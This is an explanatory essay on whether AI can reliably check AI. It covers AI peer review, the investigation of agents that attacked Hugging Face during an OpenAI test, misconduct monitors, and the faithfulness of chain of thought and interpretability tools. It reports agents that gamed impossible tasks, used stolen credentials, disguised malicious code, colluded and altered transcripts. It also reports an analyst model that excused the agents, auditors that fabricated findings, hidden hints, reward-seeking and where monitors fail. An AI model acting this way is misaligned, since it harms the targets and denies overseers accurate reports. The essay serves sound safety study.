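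Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to people's. The researchers also had nine AI systems act as the senior academic who makes the final decision. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected after they read the AI reviews, but a majority recommended rejecting it when they read the original human reviews instead. Across all the papers, the nine unanimously contradicted the conference 11.2% of the time after reading AI reviews and 5.8% of the time after reading human ones.

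Some of that gap is expected, because the conferences based their decisions on those same human reviews. The conferences may also have been wrong about some papers, and the count of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed. The study therefore measures how far AI panels depart from human judgement, which is not quite the same as how often they are wrong. Still, if the nine were independent, their unanimous vote would be overwhelming evidence, and here it clearly was not.

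King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat unusually good human reviews on every measure they could construct. This is compatible with Mueller's result, because one AI review can be better than one human review even if a second AI review adds much less than a second human one.

### What a 99% detection rate shows

Individual checkers are also improving very quickly, which is a good reason for optimism. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) describe CRED, a benchmark that measures how well AI checkers find errors in economics papers that evaluate government policies. Their project had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers, far more than it could afford to have experts review. The main measure is *recall*, the share of known errors that a checker finds. For the best models, recall rose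 from about 30% in early 2025 to five in six by February 2026, and one model reached 99% in July 2026. The cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

Better checkers also limit the damage from shared errors. If any member of a panel can reject a paper, the panel misses only the errors that every member misses, so its miss rate cannot exceed that of its best member. If one checker misses 1% of errors, the panel misses at most 1%, however similar the other models are. Models' mistakes can become more alike, as Goel and colleagues found, but the similarity matters less if the mistakes also become rare enough.

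This argument works only if the 99% holds for the errors in real papers. A benchmark has to use errors that the testers already know about, and often they plant them. The great advantage is that nobody has to rely on a model to locate the errors. But a high score is evidence only about the kinds of error in the test. CRED uses a list of error types that its creators expect to grow. If 10% of the errors in AI-written papers are of kinds that nobody thought to list, and the checker misses all of these, it will find 99% of the other 90%, which is only about 89% of the total.

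The missing kinds of error are likely to be the ones that are hard for an AI checker to catch. An error that survives in a finished AI-written paper is one the AI writer failed to notice, and a similar AI checker may well miss it too. An error that somebody inserted into a sound paper has not already escaped an AI writer's notice. Ghanem's ratio would measure the difference, but calculating it requires a sample of the AI's own errors that was found without relying on AI.

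Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a checker that objected to every sentence would have perfect recall. To address this, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests reviewers on 45 copies with planted errors and 15 without for each group of papers. Three language models then decide by majority whether a review found the planted error. This is easier than finding the error, because the models are given a description of it, but it reintroduces some unverified AI judgement into the measurement.

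The CRED paper reports two further weaknesses in the checkers. Their recall drops when a paper contains several errors, as many bad papers do, and their stated confidence is not accurate enough to show which papers still need a human reader.

### Making checkers more independent

The easiest panel to set up is one model asked the same question several times, and it is also the least independent. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error a model learned consistently in training will turn up in every sample.

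Using models from different developers helps, and the programming experiments suggest that it helps more than other easy changes. But developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes build on the same base models, so having different developers is weak evidence that models have different blind spots. Mueller's team tried six remedies, including a more varied choice of models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None of them restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores. At the least, a company should record each checker's verdict before showing it the others', because agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence. The same applies to human reviewers because, as Ghanem notes, those who see the AI's verdict first tend to adopt its assumptions.

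Giving checkers different evidence may help more than giving different models the same evidence. The same nine AI adjudicators contradicted the conferences about half as often when they had human reviews to read. In the payroll case, one checker could read A's code. Another could calculate from the tax rules what a few hundred employees should receive, without seeing the code or A's notes. A misleading comment in the code could then deceive only the first checker. Both would still make mistakes if they had outdated tax rules.

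The largest gain comes from tests that do not depend on a model's judgement. Software engineers use the term *test oracle* for any way of telling whether a program's output is right. The clerks' payslips are one example, as are a program that checks for illegal uses of memory and a proof checker that accepts only valid steps. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* takes a similar approach to numerical complaints about papers. A language model turns each complaint into a calculation, and a second call to the model confirms that the numbers appear in the paper. Ordinary software then does the arithmetic, which prevents the model from making arithmetic errors, although it can still choose the wrong calculation.

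A crude test that is independent of the first checker can help more than an excellent second checker that shares the first one's blind spot. In the earlier case, B is blind to half of A's faulty programs and misses 10% of the rest, so 55 out of 100 faulty programs get through. Adding a model C with the same blind spot and the same skill elsewhere reduces this to about 50. If the company adds the payslip test instead, and it catches only 60% of faulty programs but does so independently of B, 22 get through.

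Ghanem stresses that such tests have narrow coverage. A memory checker cannot detect that a program pays the wrong people, and no oracle of this kind can show that the specification itself is correct. The payslip test is independent of B only if the payslips include the unusual cases that A and B both get wrong.

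## What happened when investigators relied on AI to study AI agents?

In the payroll example, clerks had worked out the right answers in advance, but people investigating an accident usually have no known answers to check against. In August 2026, three researchers tried to establish what more than a thousand AI agents had done over several days. The records were far too long to read, so they gave most of the reading to a model that had taken part in the events.

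The incident happened in July, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about the program that would score their work.

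Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, put the length of the transcripts at roughly 10,000 novels, of which three people reading one a day each would have finished 18 in six days.

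The researchers instead used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, mostly to run its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the others were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had since locked away.

### How they divided the work

The three researchers chose what to look for, interviewed nine OpenAI staff and wrote the report. Copies of Sol, which they called analysis agents, did most of the remaining work. Typically, Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as an attempt to warn a human. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions.

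The researchers ran twelve of these searches on the full set of transcripts but had no time to read much of the analysis from three of them. In all, the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and buried the main findings.

People read many of the messages themselves, along with some randomly chosen parts of transcripts, but an analysis agent had picked out most of the transcript passages they read. Someone reading a passage that an agent chose can notice if the agent described it wrongly, but can't tell what the agent left out.

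Some checks did not have this weakness. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so an analysis agent built software that found moments when an agent had seen the real time and estimated the other times from those. The researchers tested the software by hiding known times one by one. The median error was 12 seconds, but most of these cases were easy because known times tend to cluster together, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The researchers then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, which gave them a comparison that did not rely on Sol's judgement. The ten times the software had read directly were right to within seconds, and the ten it had estimated were right to within a few minutes. With only ten estimates checked, a fault affecting one estimate in ten would go unnoticed about 35% of the time.

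The researchers also tested whether they had all the relevant transcripts. On their second visit, they took a random sample of messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the agent that wrote each one. It traced only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later traced six of the 15 with a more thorough search, so the analysis agent had missed half of those it could have found. By either count, most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts. In the new set, the analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of six more. If the agents in that set had written only 95% of the messages, the chance of a result at least that good would have been about 4%.

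The test was useful because it could fail, and it had failed ten days earlier. It also required little trust in the analysis agent, since a person can confirm a match by comparing the message with the action that produced it.

### An analyst that sided with its subjects

Sol often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent that reported this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked by the researchers to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the attacker had approval from "the board". This was the message board where the attacker and other agents were planning the attack.

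The second opinion made the account worse, as one would expect from two copies of a model with the same bias. Wijk and colleagues saw no outright lie from either copy, and no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the deception. They noticed the problem by looking at what the attacker had actually done.

The researchers warn that the same bias may have made other agents in their report seem better-intentioned or more impressive than they were. If Sol tends to excuse the agents, its reports of misconduct are stronger evidence than its reports of innocence. But they think Sol probably slanted their impressions in other, less predictable ways too.

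Sol also made plain mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect other errors remain.

Deception is harder to deal with. Copies of Sol had helped other agents do things they knew were out of bounds, and reading about this might have made the analysis agents more inclined to collude. The researchers noticed no lies, but they were not confident they would have noticed any, so this is only weak evidence that Sol was honest. The transcripts were also in doubt, because the agents had altered parts of about 7% of them.

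Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". The three researchers think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. They also say that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available, which is surely right. Using another developer's model would at least have avoided having Sol judge copies of itself.

### How often do AI auditors miss misconduct?

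The investigators could not measure how much Sol missed, because nobody knew everything in the transcripts. Measuring this requires transcripts that people have already labelled. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, of which people reviewed 2,690. The two main kinds of misconduct it covers are *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by cheating, and *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse than one could.

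METR used language models as monitors and set them to flag no more than 5% of the harmless transcripts, about as many false alarms as its staff could handle during an evaluation. The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. They also missed some obvious cases. In one, an agent had slowed down the clock that timed its program. The monitor gave it a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had improved the program legitimately.

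A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and two of the originals. At the same false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have gotten them to do it, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable.

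These figures probably overstate how well auditors would do in practice. METR had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, which it found through suspicious scores, keyword searches and some AI screening, so it may have missed subtler cheating. It found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, so it told a model to sandbag and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the recorded reasoning. Many of these examples are blatant. Monitors were worse at catching sandbagging when they couldn't see the reasoning, so the 80% also depends on agents revealing their intentions in what they write.

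Even if the rates are right, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when misconduct is rare. The table shows the expected results for a hypothetical auditor that reads 100,000 transcripts with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Share of transcripts with misconduct | Cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
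| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

In the last row, a reviewer would read about 62 harmless transcripts for each real case, and the auditor would still have missed 20 cases. If each transcript were nearly eight novels long, the average in the Hugging Face investigation, those 62 would total about 480 novels. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more misconduct. It may also be hard to set, because METR's monitors rarely gave scores between the two extremes.

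Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate does not require knowing which alarms are real. If an auditor catches a share *d* of misconduct and raises false alarms on a share *a* of harmless transcripts, and it flags a share *f* of all transcripts, then the share with misconduct is

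(*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

If an auditor has a detection rate *d* of 80% and a false-alarm rate *a* of 5%, and it flags 8.75% of transcripts, the formula estimates that 5% contain misconduct. The estimate is unreliable when misconduct is very rare. If the true share is 0.1% and the false-alarm rate is 4.9% instead of the assumed 5%, the formula gives a negative answer.

### When a model helps to test itself

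AI developers rely on AI in a similar way when they decide whether a new model is safe to release. In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4.6. In a section called "On evaluation integrity under time pressure," Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the results.

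*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic then largely dismissed the risk because it had found no evidence of danger. This reasoning is circular to the extent that the evidence came from tests the model had helped debug. It is less circular if people reviewed the model's changes, or if older software the model had never modified gave the same results.

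Investigators have used AI for evaluation as well as debugging. In a commentary also called *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that most of the model's system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* raises a similar concern about a later model, that agreement among evaluators from one model family may only reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic does test Claude for self-preference, but that test does not measure shared blind spots. *Section 4b*, a summary of another Anthropic system card, reports only a marginal self-preference bias in Opus 4.6.

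The practice has continued. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites an "automated alignment assessment" for its finding that Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic also has some evidence that does not depend on Claude's claims being true. In one of its tests, a person working with an AI auditor had to pick out models that were overtly trying to sabotage the company. They identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, but the test provides little evidence about detecting models that hide their sabotage.

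AI auditors can also raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) at first rewarded auditors for finding concerning behaviour or for identifying a hidden behaviour in the model they investigated. The auditors learned to fabricate alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Results improved when a judge compared pairs of investigations instead, though the auditors also needed practice on harmless models to keep false alarms low. Because the hidden behaviours and the harmless models are known in advance, findings can be checked against them, but the reward now depends on the judge's opinion of which investigation is better.

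Evidence from outside a company's own tests can change its conclusions. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The card also reports that results from outside testing by METR were consistent with Anthropic's assessment of a different risk, that the model would speed up AI research.

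### Which findings stand without the analysis agents?

Readers can accept several of the main findings about the Hugging Face incident with little or no trust in Sol. Hugging Face has published its own account of the attack, including when it cut off the agents' access. A plain text search for the message board's address found 1,196 transcripts, which matches the figure of about 1,200 agents on the board. Simple pattern-matching rules produced the count of more than 70,000 messages and files. Analysis agents wrote most of those rules, and Wijk and colleagues are not fully confident that every rule works as intended. However, a programmer can inspect the rules without using Sol.

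The passages that the researchers read and quoted are also reliable, at least as records of what agents wrote. One agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. So at least one agent recognised the problem and carried on. We can't tell from the passage how typical this was, because an analysis agent may have chosen it for being striking.

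All these findings still depend on transcripts that OpenAI supplied and said were unredacted. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report before publication, although the researchers say that any other removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

Findings about how many agents did something, or why they did it, depend more heavily on Sol. One of Sol's searches produced the figure of 700 attackers, but more than 500 would remain even if a quarter of those were misidentified. The evidence on motives is weaker. Analysis agents judged that 97 of 100 agents joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scoring program, but the researchers had no time to check those judgements carefully.

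The least secure findings are those that something never or rarely happened. According to the report, no agent tried to alert a human, and agents very rarely reasoned about deceiving people. Sol searched for attempts to alert humans and listed ten possible cases, but only three to six turned out to involve an agent even considering it. Checking the ten could remove false alarms but could not find cases Sol had missed.

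People could test such a claim by reading transcripts at random. If 5% of the agents had tried to alert someone, 60 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one such attempt, but they would be about as long as 460 novels. A quicker test would be to plant invented warnings in some of the transcripts and count how many Sol reports. This would show how often Sol overlooks similar warnings, although a deceptive analyst might recognise the planted ones and report only those.

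## Do AI explanations of AI systems describe them truly or only convince?

The Hugging Face investigators learned about the agents' motives mainly from the agents' written reasoning and from Sol's descriptions of it. Sol's descriptions tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint. A more basic problem is that even an accurate summary of an agent's reasoning misleads if that reasoning does not match what made the agent act.

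### A convincing explanation can name the wrong cause

A *plausible* explanation makes sense to its reader, while a *faithful* one matches what caused the system's behaviour. Suppose the payroll company uses a model to choose which overtime claims an accountant should audit, and the model picks every claim that arrives as a scanned paper form. One of these is a warehouse worker's claim for 14 hours in one day, and the model's explanation for picking it is that the hours are unusually high. The accountant agrees, because few people work 14 hours. An engineer could discover the actual cause by submitting four versions of the same claim.

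| Hours claimed | Typed form | Scanned form |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not picked | Picked |
| 14 | Not picked | Picked |

The explanation is unfaithful because the hours don't affect whether the claim is audited, although 14 hours is unusually high. The faithful explanation, that somebody scanned the form, would sound absurd to the accountant, but it reveals the fault, which is that anyone who types a claim can exaggerate the hours without facing an audit. Asking model B whether the original explanation is reasonable would not help, because B would compare it with what people generally know about overtime and find it sensible.

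Researchers can seldom test every possible cause like this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that they rely instead on indirect measures of faithfulness, which are based on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This makes their answers more accurate, but the text is not necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer.

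Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting hints in 2023, and Chen and colleagues extended the test in 2025. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Some switches happen by chance. If 40 of 100 answers move to the hinted option and three move to each of the two remaining options, chance probably accounts for about three of the 40.

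Chen's team used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user and a leaked piece of grading code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Young ran a similar test on 12 models with published parameters. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged the hint least often, 35.5% of the time, when it was an answer that the researcher had attributed to the model earlier in the conversation.

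Users may see even less than these figures suggest, because they often read only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. These counts rely on keywords, though, and a model can mention a hint without stating that the hint changed its answer.

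In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Redwood Research used an AI system to test 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed hints. The paper contradicts Anthropic's system cards, which had stated that recent models no longer follow hints often enough to test whether they disclose them. Every model was less likely to disclose a hint that led it to the right answer than one that led it to a wrong answer, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points after the researchers excluded questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly without a hint. The gap is a problem because a correct answer gives people little reason to check how the model got it.

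The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI and Google show users only a summary of their models' reasoning, as Anthropic does for its newer models, so the full reasoning may mention some hints that the summary omits.

The figures also depend on another AI, which reads the reasoning and decides whether it discloses the hint. When Redwood gave the same DeepSeek-R1 reasoning to two versions of Claude, the older one found much less disclosure than the newer one, and nobody had correct labels to show which was right. Young reports that three automated methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. People can read a sample and settle whether it mentions a hint, but it is harder to judge from the text whether the model's argument depended on the hint.

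Hints in real work may also come from an email or a document that an agent opens. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and then asked a question whose answer the preference might affect. One scenario was a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool. Among answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

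All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary spelled it out. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed the gap between tool and message for seven of them. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because they became less open about information in the user's message.

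Gema and colleagues then asked GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as a monitor, to score how far each answer had been tailored. The monitor would score an answer that followed a preference higher than one that did not about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer added at most two percentage points.

A model can also mention something that had no effect. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step in a model's reasoning by rerunning the model many times from just before the step and just after it. In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost identical because both raised the possibility of a mistake. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the text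 were better than a simple baseline at picking out the steps that mattered, but did much worse than the data would have allowed. Training a judge for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, and much less when it was right.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of what the model does next. If an agent writes that it will delete a log and then deletes it, a monitor reading the text gets a warning, whatever caused the deletion. Du and colleagues also cite research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so hint tests may underestimate how much it would reveal about a complicated plan. But this gives little protection against a simple bias, such as picking every scanned form, because a model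 doesn't need to reason to follow that either.

### Asking a model about itself

Someone who doubts the written reasoning can ask the model afterwards why it gave its answer. The model then has to write a new explanation, which it can base on general knowledge of why people usually make such decisions.

People also give convincing but false explanations of their own choices. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the faces before asking for reasons. Many participants did not notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. These explanations read much like those of real choices. The experimenters could tell the explanations were wrong because they had a separate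 record of each choice.

Researchers can check a model's explanation of itself by testing it against what the model does. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes one such check, in which a model classifies a film review as positive or negative and then edits the review so that its own verdict would change. The researchers show the edited review to the model in a new conversation. If the verdict stays the same, the model was wrong about what would change it. Llama 2 and Mistral were consistently faithful only on film reviews, and Falcon did poorly on every task. These models are now old, but the check works on any model, and it can catch errors in a consistent model that would pass if it graded itself.

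*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts in a question that most affect a model's answer with those the model mentions in its explanation. Tests on three models revealed explanations that were plausible but unfaithful.

### One model describing the inside of another

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called *activations*, which people cannot read directly. Researchers can look for patterns in these numbers without asking the model for its reasons. But a large model has too many internal parts for people to study one by one, so researchers also use AI to study them.

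Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the older GPT-2. A neuron here is a single internal unit that responds more strongly to some words than to others. The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation on each word, and wrote a short explanation, such as "references to Canadian cities".
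2. GPT-4 used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a passage.
3. A program scored the explanation by how closely these predictions matched the neuron's real activations.

AI is involved at every step, including the final score, which depends on how GPT-4 interpreted the explanation. An explanation that people would misunderstand can score well if GPT-4 interprets it correctly. But the process is only partly self-grading, because GPT-4's predictions are compared with real activations from GPT-2, and many of the predictions were wrong. In its announcement, which AI Singapore republished in 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did.

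Even a good score would not have shown that an explanation was true. If every passage about Toronto also mentions ice hockey, then "Canadian cities" and "ice hockey" will predict the neuron's activity equally well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons played the causal role the explanations implied. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind.

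Newer methods train a model to translate activations into language. An *activation oracle* receives another model's activations and a question about them in English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training one on tasks with known answers, such as identifying the other model's instructions, and then testing it on harder tasks. In one test, the oracle must find a secret word that researchers trained the other model to hide.

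An activation oracle's answers normally come with no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence in answers about secret words. Listing the possible words in advance and having the oracle score each one worked best, but an auditor who does not know what kind of problem to expect would have no such list.

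*Natural language autoencoders*, or NLAs, do not need known answers for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for a close match. The researchers measure the match by the fraction of variance explained:

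1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the fraction is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure does not require the description to be true or even readable. The descriptions are in ordinary English because the researchers trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style.

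The researchers therefore also ran several tests where they knew what information an activation should contain, and the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They also had AI agents investigate a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. Agents with an NLA found the root cause without seeing the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test that recovered the secret word from most of the models trained to hide one.

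AI graders scored much of this evidence, though people checked some of their work. For example, two of the researchers read 186 descriptions for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and they agreed with the AI grader 97% of the time.

The tests also showed that the descriptions often include false claims about the text the model was reading, such as quotations that do not appear in it. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for recurring themes and confirming them by another method.

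Šekrst and Geld explain why a description can allow better reconstruction without being more truthful. Suppose a description reads, "This activation goes with words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." If the first half is enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation, the second half could be false without lowering the score. Reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Chalnev on a similar system, in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this to show mainly that the process worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

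Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score depends somewhat on whether the claims are true. But the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text. People most want to check claims about what the model is thinking, which nobody can compare with a transcript.

### Why training can favour persuasion

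Developers often train a model by having a person or another AI grade its answers. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score depends on what the grader approves of, so a model can score higher by becoming more accurate or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and the grader approves 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The grader then approves 75% of all answers, and 84% of the approved ones are correct. If the model learns to defend its wrong answers so well that the grader approves 70% of them, overall approval rises to 84%. To get the same increase through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 88% of the time. But it is still right only 70% of the time, and the share of approved answers that are correct has fallen to 75%.

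In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming problems. One proposed remedy is debate, in which a second AI has an incentive to expose misleading answers.

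Rewarding only correct final answers avoids this incentive, because the reasoning doesn't have to convince the grader, but it doesn't reward faithful reasoning either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded correct answers and the right format, regardless of what the reasoning contained. In the experiments by Chen's team, some models learned to exploit hints for reward but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

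Training can also make a model follow its grader when it believes its developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which the two preferences were reversed. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

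| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This experiment did not measure whether the model's explanations were faithful. But if a model chooses its actions by predicting what the grader will reward, it presumably chooses its explanations the same way. Training will not favour faithful explanations if the grader cannot tell them from ones that are only convincing.

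### Can readers tell the difference?

People seem poor at telling which parts of a model's reasoning mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using reasoning that two models had written for simple mathematics problems. They removed earlier sentences one at a time to see whether this changed a later sentence the model wrote. Then they asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences had made the difference. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

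However, this was a strict test. In one example, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing it changed how the model's explanation continued but may not have affected the calculation. The result shows that people cannot reconstruct how one sentence leads to the next, but they might still notice larger faults, such as a forgotten condition.

An explanation can also make people trust advice they should reject. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was correct. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) reports that people tended to trust a model's responses whatever kind of explanation came with them. When they could compare several responses, they preferred ones with explanations, though false explanations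 lowered their trust. Comparison may therefore help people spot a false statement, but it would not have helped the accountant, because the model's statement about the 14 hours was true.

### Testing an explanation by changing the cause

An explanation that names a cause also predicts what will happen if that cause changes. Researchers can make the change, called an *intervention*, and check the prediction without having to trust whoever wrote the explanation. The accountant, for example, could have tested the explanation by retyping the scanned form and submitting it again.

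Researchers can do the same inside a model. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of the model's internal activity suggested that it first represented "Texas" and then used that to reach "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably not have changed the answer in this way if the Texas representation had played no part in it. Anyone can read this result without another model's help.

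Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA description in a similar way. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description suggested that Claude planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat."

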